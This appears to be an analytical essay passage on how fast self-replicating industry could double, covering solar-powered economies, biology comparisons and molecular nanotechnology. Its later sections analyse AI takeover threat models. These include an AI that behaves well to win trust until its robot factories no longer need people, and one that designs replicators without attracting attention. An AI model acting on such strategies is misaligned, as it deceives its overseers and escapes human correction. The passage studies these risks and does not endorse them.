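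A reader of the third part, who had made a cruder estimate for a machine shop that copies itself, suggested shrinking everything. He argued that most industrial processes run N times faster at one Nth of the size, and that his shop would double in about five weeks at a fifth of normal size. Small organisms also tend to breed faster. He acknowledged that ovens, heat flow and electric motors do not speed up in this way, and that the tiny shops would eventually have to make full-sized goods.

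### Why one slow industry holds back the rest

To find what would limit growth, Binder calculates a payback time for each industry, which is how long it must run to make enough of its own product to build a copy of its capacity. The calculation includes what its suppliers use. For electricity, this means counting the power used to make the steel for a power station and the furnace that produced that steel.

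He compares two versions of the automated economy. Both assume wartime schedules and no facilities for people, and neither includes building delays. With present technology, the economy can grow at a rate of 1.15 a year and double in about 7 months. If it runs entirely on electricity from solar panels of today's type, the rate falls to 0.48 and doubling takes about 17 months.

| Industry | Payback time, present technology | Payback time, all solar |
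|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

The solar industry shows how one industry can limit the growth of all the others. Its exact payback time is 1.566 years, so to raise its output by one unit a year, it must first use 1.566 units of electricity to build new capacity. If it grows at a rate g, it uses a share g × 1.566 of its output to expand. That share cannot exceed 1, so g cannot exceed 1/1.566, or 0.64 a year. The economy cannot outgrow its power supply for long, however fast its steelworks could multiply. The actual rate is lower because the steelworks need power too. At 0.48 a year, three-quarters of all electricity goes into building more power supply, leaving a quarter for expanding everything else.

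The economy's growth rate is often well below the cap, though. With present technology, the slowest industry in the table, oil and gas, could grow at a rate of 9 a year and double in four weeks, yet the whole economy would take seven months. Each industry needs the products of many others, and the small delays and costs add up. Binder calculates that even free energy would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five and a half months. Evidence that a power supply could double in weeks therefore removes one obstacle but doesn't show how fast the rest of the economy could grow.

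### A power supply designed to copy itself

Binder then asks how short the energy payback time could become if engineers had decades to improve the equipment. Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy spent building it. Large installations of silicon solar panels now take about a year. Most of their weight is there to help them survive decades outdoors. That durability is wasted if the energy supply doubles every few months, so he designs every part to last one year.

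His panel is a plastic film, more like the sheeting that farmers lay over fields than a glass panel. Robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. Inside are two light-absorbing layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, made of perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, staples included, and takes 4.08 megajoules to make. At a sunny site, that square metre would deliver about 40 watts on average over day and night:

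4,080,000 joules / 40 watts = 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours

The film alone would generate the energy used to make it in about the time the fastest duckweed takes to double. Most of the energy goes into the rest of the system. If the power has to travel 1,000 kilometres and last through the night, each watt of supply needs 0.15 megajoules for the panels, 0.57 for cables, converters and transmission lines, and 0.17 for batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron and back into rust. One watt takes 10.4 days to generate the total of 0.90 megajoules.

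Better chemistry could shorten the payback time, but thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice that minimum. If every material in the design took only its minimum energy to produce, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4.

### Adding the factories

The payback time leaves out the energy used to make the smelters, workshops and lorries that build the power supply. That energy would be negligible if it were spread over decades of use, but in an industry growing quickly, at a rate g per day, the machines are on average only 1/g days old.

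An aluminium smelting cell shows how Binder counts this. In his design it takes 2.6 trillion joules to build, and each year it turns out aluminium that took 62 trillion joules to make. In about 16 days it has handled as much energy as went into building it. Binder calls this the cell's breakeven time. He estimates one for each of 36 processes and multiplies it by that process's share of the payback time. The products add up to a single number, C. If T is the payback time when factories cost nothing, the payback time with factories is T + g × C. Since g can be at most one divided by the payback time,

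C × g² + T × g = 1

For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, T is 10.4 days and C is 154. The equation gives g = 0.054 a day, so the power supply doubles in 13 days. It would double in about 7 days if the factories didn't have to be doubled too. Binder then adds the time that materials spend in processing and the time it takes to build the plants. Most plants take two to three weeks to build, but the hottest, the aluminium cell and the porcelain kiln, take up to five.

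| Design | Energy payback time | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km of transmission, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km of transmission, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

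These figures assume that all the factories are next to each other. Even with a twelve-day delay at every step between them, the doubling time would stay at about a month or less. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, the 1,000-kilometre system with storage would double in 32 days instead of 13, not counting delays.

Doubling in weeks could not last long. Binder's film could supply about 6,000 trillion watts if it covered all the land on Earth, and he puts present use at 18 trillion. Reaching that limit from present use would take only 8.4 doublings, or four and a half months at 16 days each. Some materials would run short earlier. At about 100 trillion watts, the design would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves hold. Tin would run short near 1,000 trillion watts, and copper somewhat later. Seawater could supply iodine at a higher price, and Binder thinks engineers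 could design the caesium out.

### What the design assumes and leaves out

No manufacturer yet makes cells of this kind at scale. Small cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory. Finished panels are less efficient, at 22% to 25%, and Binder assumes 25%. His batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, or 8,760 hours, but researchers have run it for hundreds of hours. He also assumes plentiful robot labour and just-in-time deliveries.

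Binder had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimate the size and construction time of the lightest workable plant for each of the 36 processes. When he compared the ten most important with current American industries, most came out between one and six times lighter for the work they do, two came out heavier, and the transport fleet came out 19 times lighter. This comparison makes gross errors less likely, but it doesn't establish that anyone could run a chemical works built to last a year. Binder says not to take the precise numbers too seriously. He trusts the rough size of the answer because the energy required is spread over many parts, so a mistake about one would change the total only a little.

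Binder's calculation includes the energy needed to build the mines, smelters and vehicles behind the power system, but he did not work out how fast industry could make complex machines such as robots, vehicles and computer chips. This omission may matter more than what the calculation includes. He thinks production of these machines could well grow more slowly than the power system, since it needs long supply chains and advanced manufacturing, and he finds its limits hard to work out from physics.

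Readers had already questioned Binder, who posts on LessWrong as djbinder, about chips. One suspected that advanced chip factories would be the main bottleneck, because the industry is very complex and takes years to expand. This reader doubted that heavier spending could double the industry's size every year, but did not think this would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of an automated economy's factories and equipment, and that an economy can make up for long building times by starting more factories. He granted that his tables might hide the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to mass-produce than the most advanced ones.

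Binder's reply works for an economy that doubles once a year, but it is much weaker at the speed of his solar design. Starting more factories early helps only if the economy can spare the materials, and an economy that doubles every 16 days was less than a quarter of its current size five weeks ago. His own figures support this objection. A plant for simple silicon power switches takes 151 days to handle as much energy as went into building it, almost ten times as long as an aluminium cell, and the factories that make AI chips are far more elaborate.

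### What algae and duckweed can and cannot show

Binder mentions organisms only after finishing this calculation. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, which he accepts as proof that much faster self-copying is possible, but he does not use their doubling time as an estimate. Algae cannot generate electricity, hold up large structures or move energy over long distances, and an economy needs all three.

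Binder's solar figures help explain the difference. An algal cell uses its energy a few thousandths of a millimetre from where it catches the light, so it needs no cables. In Binder's long-distance system, cables and converters account for nearly two-thirds of the energy needed to build it. He argues that nanotechnology would face the same energy requirements if tiny machines stored power overnight and sent it across a country, and would still take weeks to double. If the machines could do everything locally, he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days.

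A LessWrong commenter argued that animals are a poor guide to industry because their food already contains the energy they need, while an industry has to build its own power stations. Those stations supply everything else the industry runs, so the time they take to generate the energy used to build them gives a rough idea of how fast the whole industry could double. That time is a year, compared with a doubling time of two days for flies. Duckweed is a counterexample, since it lives on light, air and dissolved minerals and can still double in little more than a day.

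The commenter replied that duckweed more often takes 1.3 to 4.5 days to double, and that it avoids most of what slows other plants because it has no trunk or branches to build and nearly all its cells either catch light or absorb nutrients. He also ranked raw materials by the energy needed to use them. Reusing tissue that other organisms have made takes a few megajoules per kilogram, building from carbon dioxide and water takes tens of megajoules, and extracting elements from solid rock, as industry must, takes perhaps ten times more again.

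The ranking is too pessimistic about materials made from rock. In Binder's accounts, making a kilogram of steel takes 13 megajoules, less than the roughly 17 stored in a kilogram of dry plant matter. Copper takes 37 and aluminium 76. Metals therefore take at most a few times more energy per kilogram than plant tissue, which does not explain why industry doubles hundreds of times more slowly than duckweed. Weight explains more of the difference, because present solar panels contain far more material than they need to catch light. Binder's 100-gram film comes much closer to using as little material as a leaf.

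Duckweed is a counterexample to the claim that anything gathering its own energy must take months to double. But it is little guide to how fast machinery could double, because duckweed produces only more duckweed.

### Heat and the size of the whole

The same commenter argued that small machines lose their surface-area advantage once there are so many that they pile up and block each other. Small things have more surface for their weight, so they shed heat and take in materials quickly, which is one reason to expect tiny replicators to be fast. In a heap, how fast they do this depends on the shape of the whole heap, and large machines can be spread out flat just as well as small ones.

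He thought industry was already near that point, because everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes, which he put at a centimetre-thick layer over the Earth. It would be nearer to a millimetre. But a rough calculation shows why total size matters anyway:

power needed = g × mass × energy per kilogram

Most of that 1.1 trillion tonnes is concrete, gravel and brick, so suppose a kilogram costs only 2 megajoules on average.

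| Doubling time | Power needed to double everything people have built | Multiple of present power use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 48 trillion watts | about 3 |
| 16 days | 1,100 trillion watts | about 60 |
| 1 day | 18,000 trillion watts | about 1,000 |

Doubling in a day would take three times as much power as Binder's film could deliver from all the land on Earth, and almost all of that power would end up as heat. A self-copying industry would need less power because it would not have to copy every road and house, but it would also contain more steel and machinery per tonne. The fastest doubling times are possible only while the industry is small compared with the present economy. This limit also applies to Forethought's forecast, in which doubling times shorten as the industry grows.

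### Reinvestment, and how soon growth would start

Maximum growth rates assume that nobody consumes anything. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Reinvesting only a fifth would slow growth to a fifth of the maximum rate if industry replaced its worn-out plant first and took the fifth from what remained. Growth would be slower still if the fifth also had to cover replacements, as it roughly does in the American economy today.

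In economists' standard formula for how much a society would choose to save, growth equals the maximum rate minus a discount for impatience, all divided by a number that measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. Estimates of that number run from about 1 to 2, so people would reinvest between half and nearly all of output. Binder thinks competition would push the share up. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested all its output while the other reinvested only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

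A reader asked who would buy all the output, since a monthly doubling seems to need people who buy a car every other day. Others answered that the owners of automated factories need no customers, because they could build for an arms race or to remake the world to suit an ideology. The reader accepted that this was possible but doubted that economies normally work that way. The disagreement is about what the owners would want, and input-output tables contain no evidence on that.

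Starting from today's economy would also take time, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Suppose investors put a fixed amount of goods, I, into an automated sector each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. Its stock of plant after t years is

K = (I / g) × (e^(g × t) − 1)

If I is 5% of a year's national output and g is 0.8, the stock is worth about 8% of a year's output after one year, 63% after three and more than three years' output after five. Doubling the investment would make the stock reach the larger sizes only about ten months sooner. In Binder's fuller model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two more to double again, so the first doublings would take much longer than at the maximum rate.

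Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2026, thought that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair description, because the calculations assume that machines can already do all the work. Binder makes a similar point, arguing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen.

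He does argue that growth would follow once the machines existed. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that the freed workers could learn the remaining tasks and would live near the factories. He also argues that if one country banned the robots, another could build them and grow rich. That would be a strong temptation, but governments have sometimes held back from profitable technologies, and there is no record of how they behave when a technology offers an industry that doubles every year.

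## Fast replication in AI takeover scenarios

Binder's calculations don't address who would decide to build a self-copying industry. In AI takeover scenarios, AI systems with goals of their own make that decision, and people lose the power to reverse it. The doubling time would affect how long a hostile AI needed people for chips, electricity and repairs before its own industry could supply them.

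An AI could get such an industry by directing people and robots to build more robots, along with the mines, power plants and chip factories that robots need. Or it could design molecular machines that build products and more molecular machines from simple chemicals. Forethought treats nanotechnology as a later stage of the industrial explosion that robot factories begin. In some takeover scenarios, the AI skips the robot factories and goes straight from a laboratory to machines that multiply on their own. Robot factories take up land and use a lot of power, so governments could notice them early.

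### How much the speed changes

A million robots become about a billion in ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The table shows how long that takes at different doubling times, and how much an industry would grow during a nine-month lead over its rivals.

| Doubling time | From a million robots to a billion | Growth in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 1.7-fold |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 8-fold |
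| 6 weeks (about a brown rat's) | 14 months | 90-fold |
| 1 month | 10 months | 512-fold |
| 2 days (about a fruit fly's) | 20 days | more than Earth could hold |

Given ten years, governments could pass laws, hold several elections or fight a war over the robots, but they could do very little in 20 days.

In an online discussion, Davidson considered a company that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any intellectual work that people can, nine months before anyone else. The company owns $1 trillion of physical capital, and the rest of the world owns about $500 trillion. To overtake everyone else before they catch up, the company would have to double its capital every month for nine months, since 2⁹ is 512. Davidson bet against this happening right after AGI, when he expects a doubling to take about a year.

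Another participant pointed out that the first doubling could be slower if later ones sped up. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, as in Forethought's middle case, but smoothly instead of in steps. The time to grow by a factor *S* is then

time = (3 / r₀) × (1 − S^(−1/3))

where r₀ is the starting growth rate. If the first doublings take about 2.4 months, r₀ is 0.29 a month, and the company grows 512-fold in nine months.

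Davidson started the clock at AGI because rivals who got it before the company had outgrown them would still own more factories. They would build more in their next doubling, learn more from it, and pull further ahead. But he accepted that much smarter AI might learn more from each machine. He also agreed that the clock should start later, when AI software stops improving rapidly, because until then the company would keep its advantage in thinking and have time for robot experiments.

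Davidson then offered the inputs he thought might be most plausible: a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital, and robots that double in about a month and then faster. The company would now need 11 doublings in six months. If its capital doubled steadily every month, it would reach only $16 trillion. If the doublings sped up as in the formula, it would pass $500 trillion in four months. The answer depends heavily on whether costs keep falling that quickly, which nobody has measured for robots. Davidson still bet against the company, but thought its chances were better than he had before.

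The same sums apply to an AI that had taken control of the company.

### Takeover through robot factories

In his interview with Patel, Shulman expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, to come mainly from software. A better chip design helps only with chips that haven't been made yet, whereas better software can run immediately on every existing chip. Factories make tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year. If each chip did the work of 40 or more researchers, he says, the workforce behind AI progress would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

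Shulman and Patel discuss the odds of a takeover in terms of whether developers manage to align AI systems, so that they reliably do what their developers intend, before that explosion. Shulman is more optimistic about this than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. On this view, the dangerous period could begin before robots had doubled even once. The speed at which robots copy themselves, which Shulman estimates from costs, would then mainly determine how long a hostile AI would need people.

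The order of events is similar in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an American company's AI wins the trust of its managers and the government by giving excellent advice. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. In 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI systems plan the factories and governments waive regulations. Displaced workers move there for high wages, and the AI guides them using phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to expand capacity further.

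By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it were truly autonomous, but that it doubles faster because it can trade with the rest of the world. If monthly output doubled over the course of 2029, the zones would make about 17 million robots that year, fewer than the number of electric cars people bought in 2025. The AI has only a modest robot industry when it gains control, which it does because people keep helping it.

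Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the human economy doubles about every 20 years and that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. They think a robot economy might eventually double in weeks, as plants and insects can. They also imagine an engineered alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months, with other organisms and floating factories turning it into products.

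If it kept doubling at a constant rate, the alga would grow from one cell to a layer over the whole ocean in about 85 doublings, or six weeks. But a floating mat that has used up the space around it can grow only at its edge, so the alga would need to start in thousands of places or rely on currents to carry it. The open ocean is also short of nitrogen, phosphorus and iron, and even duckweeds grow much more slowly in natural waters than in the laboratory.

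*AI 2027* doesn't use the insect and algae doubling times in its plot. Growth in the story accelerates about 30-fold over a few years, shortening a 20-year doubling time to about eight months. The plot therefore depends on the car factory example, and the insects and algae show how much faster growth might become later.

Kokotajlo's team has since moved its date for superintelligence from around the end of 2027 to 2030. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives the later date for a world in which the American and Chinese governments don't act, and recommends that they agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes economic growth under the plan as "roughly doubling every year". If that means the economy itself doubles, rather than its growth rate, the team has kept its estimate of physical growth while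 moving superintelligence later.

According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and their output was doubling every six months. At that rate they would reach a million a month in about 2030. Epoch AI warns that this growth starts from a tiny base, and output of robot arms, a more established product, doubles only every eight years. The projection also assumes that people run the factories. To match *AI 2027*, superintelligent management would have to reach a million a month more than a year sooner.

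A defender of fast forecasts argued on LessWrong that if AI companies are close to fully automating AI research, they are probably also close to robots that can build power plants and mines. A commenter who had spent a lot of time in industrial plants disagreed, expecting self-building factories to take years even in an extremely aggressive case because of permits, raw materials and transport. The commenter added that even folding sheet metal is very hard for machine learning. The defender's inference looks weak, since an AI gets feedback much faster from software research than from bending metal. In *AI 2027*, however, governments remove the permits and people do much of the early work, which answers part of the objection.

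### Living things as proof of molecular machines

The molecular route goes back to Eric Drexler, an American engineer who proposed in a 1981 paper that people could build machines to assemble products molecule by molecule. As evidence, he pointed to ribosomes and to bacteria, which copy all their own machinery. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined a replicator that copied itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is close to the doubling time of *E. coli* in rich broth. Ten hours allow 36 doublings, so one replicator would become 68 billion. Drexler added that the copies would outweigh the Earth within two days if they didn't run out of chemicals long before then.

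The chemist Richard Smalley objected that such a machine would need impossibly small fingers to control every atom. In the exchange known as the *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes work without such fingers, and that he proposed positioning reactive molecules rather than individual atoms. He also wanted to start from biology. Notes by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015) on a conversation with him describe devices built from biological molecules that would construct more capable devices, and eventually dry factories making hard materials.

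Drexler designed such a factory in *Nanosystems* (1992). According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, it would make an object of about a kilogram in about an hour. If the factory weighed about as much as its product, it could therefore double in about an hour. But it starts from a prepared solution of small organic molecules, and the hour doesn't include the time needed to make them. Similarly, the ten-minute doubling time of *Vibrio natriegens* in broth doesn't include the time needed to make the nutrients. Larger designs that gather their own materials are far slower. A proposed 443-ton space probe in the same survey would take 53.7 years to copy itself.

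Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply Drexler's argument to AI takeover in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They describe algae as solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide that double in less than a day. Algae also contain ribosomes, which make proteins that can produce harder materials such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nature "provides an existence proof that some truly extraordinary physical machines are possible" for anyone clever enough to use ribosomes in ways that people haven't.

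They claim that living things set only a lower bound on what machines could do. A superintelligence with Drexler's technology, they write, could make tiny factories that double every hour, live on sunlight and air, and group together to build things as large as power plants. Living things can already double that fast, and *E. coli* doubles three times in an hour. The boldest part of the claim is what the machines could make and live on. The fastest cyanobacteria take about two hours to double on light and minerals, and Binder, basing his estimate on energy, could not rule out a doubling time of several days for tiny machines that collected and used their power on the spot.

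Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a paper by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas, in which machines a thousandth of a millimetre across multiply until they block out the sky in less than three days. A single machine of that size would need about 89 doublings to cover the Earth, so each doubling would take around 50 minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a middling estimate, since some of its assumptions are cautious and others are not. They think the shortest physically possible time might be anywhere from three hours to 30 days, which implies doubling times from two minutes to eight hours.

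They argue that engineers should outdo nature because natural selection spreads improvements slowly, can only adjust existing designs, and rarely makes several useful changes at once. The argument about slowness is weakest for the organisms that breed fastest. By their formula, a mutation that gives a 3% advantage spreads through 100,000 organisms in 768 generations, which takes 16 months at the estimated 567 generations a year for wild *E. coli*. The other two arguments are stronger because they concern designs that no series of small, useful changes could reach.

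Yudkowsky and Soares leave the design to the superintelligence. They acknowledge that even if such machines are physically possible, early superintelligent systems may not be able to build them, and they only guess that these systems could. The problem "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" to them, and they don't expect testing to take long. Living things offer no evidence for this guess, since nobody designed them. Their book doesn't depend on the guess, because its takeover story deliberately leaves out any general ability to build things atom by atom. They think people would lose even to a superintelligence that lacked this ability.

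### The case against "diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky had earlier called tiny self-copying machines of this kind "diamondoid bacteria", with "diamondoid" meaning made of strong, diamond-like materials. titotal (2023), a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, examined how far researchers had got with building anything like them in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*.

From the early 2000s, Freitas, Ralph Merkle and others worked on a "nanofactory" that would build with diamond. They hoped to have the main techniques working by 2023 and commercial factories by 2030. In an early paper, they simulated a tool meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale a tool cannot grip and let go mechanically, so it has to bond chemically with the atoms and then break the bond. The version tipped with germanium failed to release the atoms four times out of five, and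 the one tipped with silicon failed every time. A later paper reported reliable success with germanium, which titotal found unlikely. The tools would also tend to fuse with one another, a serious problem for a replicator, which would need huge numbers of them working side by side.

Only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. After ten months they had a few blurry images of a diamond surface. They switched to silicon, which is easier to work with, and the diamond research ended without anyone placing the carbon atoms. Titotal expects Drexler's factories to take at least 60 years at the present pace, if they are ever built. AI might speed up the calculations, but people would still have to prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why an experiment had failed.

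Kokotajlo answered that the question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. The two of them compared their guesses:

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose, self-copying factory made of diamond-like material is physically possible | 80% | 0–10% |
| Some replicator more impressive than existing life is possible, in any material | 95% | above 95% |
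| A million superintelligences could build one within a few years | about 50% | probably not |

titotal and Kokotajlo nearly agree that something better than life is possible, though titotal compared it only with bacteria and viruses and did not know how much better it could be. They disagree about the laboratory work. titotal thinks an AI would have to rely on people working at human speed or spend years building an automated laboratory, and that somebody would probably notice. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligences supported by a cooperative nation could build the laboratory in a couple of years or less. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50%, and thought titotal's numbers had no better basis.

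The founder of a molecular nanotechnology company agreed with titotal in another LessWrong discussion. He wrote that simulations that run for days or weeks often fail to match the company's experiments, and that the most accurate methods are too slow for all but the smallest systems. He expected years of laboratory work whether a person or a machine did the thinking. His opponents replied that a superintelligence might find patterns in existing data that people had missed. Nobody can test that yet, but the company's experience is direct evidence of the present obstacles.

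Yudkowsky replied to titotal that he now mostly says "covalently bonded" (held together by strong chemical bonds) because "diamondoid" makes people worry about the lack of a known way to build with diamond. The new term keeps the general idea but gives up the one material that researchers had studied in detail. Another commenter explained that stiff parts would let a machine place molecules exactly, while in a softer machine molecules drift about, steps sometimes fail, and the machine needs constant repair, much as a living cell does. If stiff materials prove unworkable, molecular replicators would resemble living things much more closely, and the doubling times of algae and bacteria would be a fairly good guide to their speed. The claim that machines could easily beat biology therefore depends on the stiff materials that Moriarty's team could not handle.

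None of this is evidence against AI takeover in general. In the LessWrong discussion of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal said the post examined only one proposed method.

### Whether Drexler needs to be right

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that an AI could replace human civilisation without molecular machines, because robot factories that copy themselves would be enough and obviously break no law of physics. For the speed of replication, it relies on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, in which Carl Feynman estimates that a shop could double in about five weeks.

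Feynman's machine is a metal shed a metre across that weighs 50 kilograms and contains robot arms and machine tools, run by an AI in a distant data centre. When someone feeds in 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, it builds a second shed in about a month. Feynman calculated this time by working out how long a machinist would need to make a shop's own tools, then dividing by five because the shed is a fifth as long as a normal shop. At five weeks per doubling, one shed would become about 1,350 in a year, and the sheds would together weigh a million tonnes after two years and four months.

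Engineers who commented thought this was too optimistic. One had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its machines often ran unattended for six hours or more, but still needed people. Another argued that manufacturers use plastics and carbide cutting tools because they are cheaper, so a shop restricted mostly to steel would get less out of its inputs. Feynman replied that he was trying to shorten the copying time, and accepted some waste as long as the product was worth more than the materials.

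In the discussion of the Drexler essay, a commenter guessed that a machine shop would need about five years to copy everything it could make for itself, about 50 times Feynman's figure. Shrinking the shop explains a factor of five, which leaves a tenfold disagreement about how much work the copying takes. Neither estimate covers making the steel and electronics. The commenter mainly asked why anyone should expect a sudden jump to machines that outgrow the whole economy, when shops that copy most of themselves from bought parts would surely come first. Those shops would have to buy more chips and bearings with every doubling, which would limit their growth and make them easier to notice.

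Another commenter thought this difference in visibility might matter more than the difference in speed. An AI that was only slightly smarter than people and had only robot factories would need help from governments and investors for years. People might then get two or three chances, rather than one, to correct a badly aligned AI. But the AI would have a strong reason to behave well until the factories could run without people, and by then it might be advising the leaders deciding whether to correct it.

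How fast replication must be therefore depends on how the AI gains control. In *AI 2027*, it gains control through trust and politics, and a doubling every year is enough. The same would hold in any scenario where people willingly build the robots. Similarly, a commenter in the nanotechnology discussion thought Yudkowsky's arguments about molecular machines were mostly unimportant because they expected weaker AI systems to make people obsolete first.

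A company or AI that had to outgrow the rest of the world during a lead of a few months would need to grow faster. Davidson's case requires a doubling time of about a month, or two to three months at the start if it then improved rapidly. A constant six-week doubling time, like a rat's, would fall short, turning $1 trillion into about $90 trillion in nine months.

An AI needs biological speeds if it starts with something small and must finish before anyone can respond. Nesov's plan requires 50 doublings to get from a gram to a billion tonnes, which would take 100 days at a fly's doubling time of two days. The same growth would take 50 years at one doubling a year, just over four years at one a month, and about two days at Drexler's rate of one an hour, provided that the machines never ran short of materials or energy. The AI would also have to design the replicator without attracting attention,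 which could take years even if the copying took only days.
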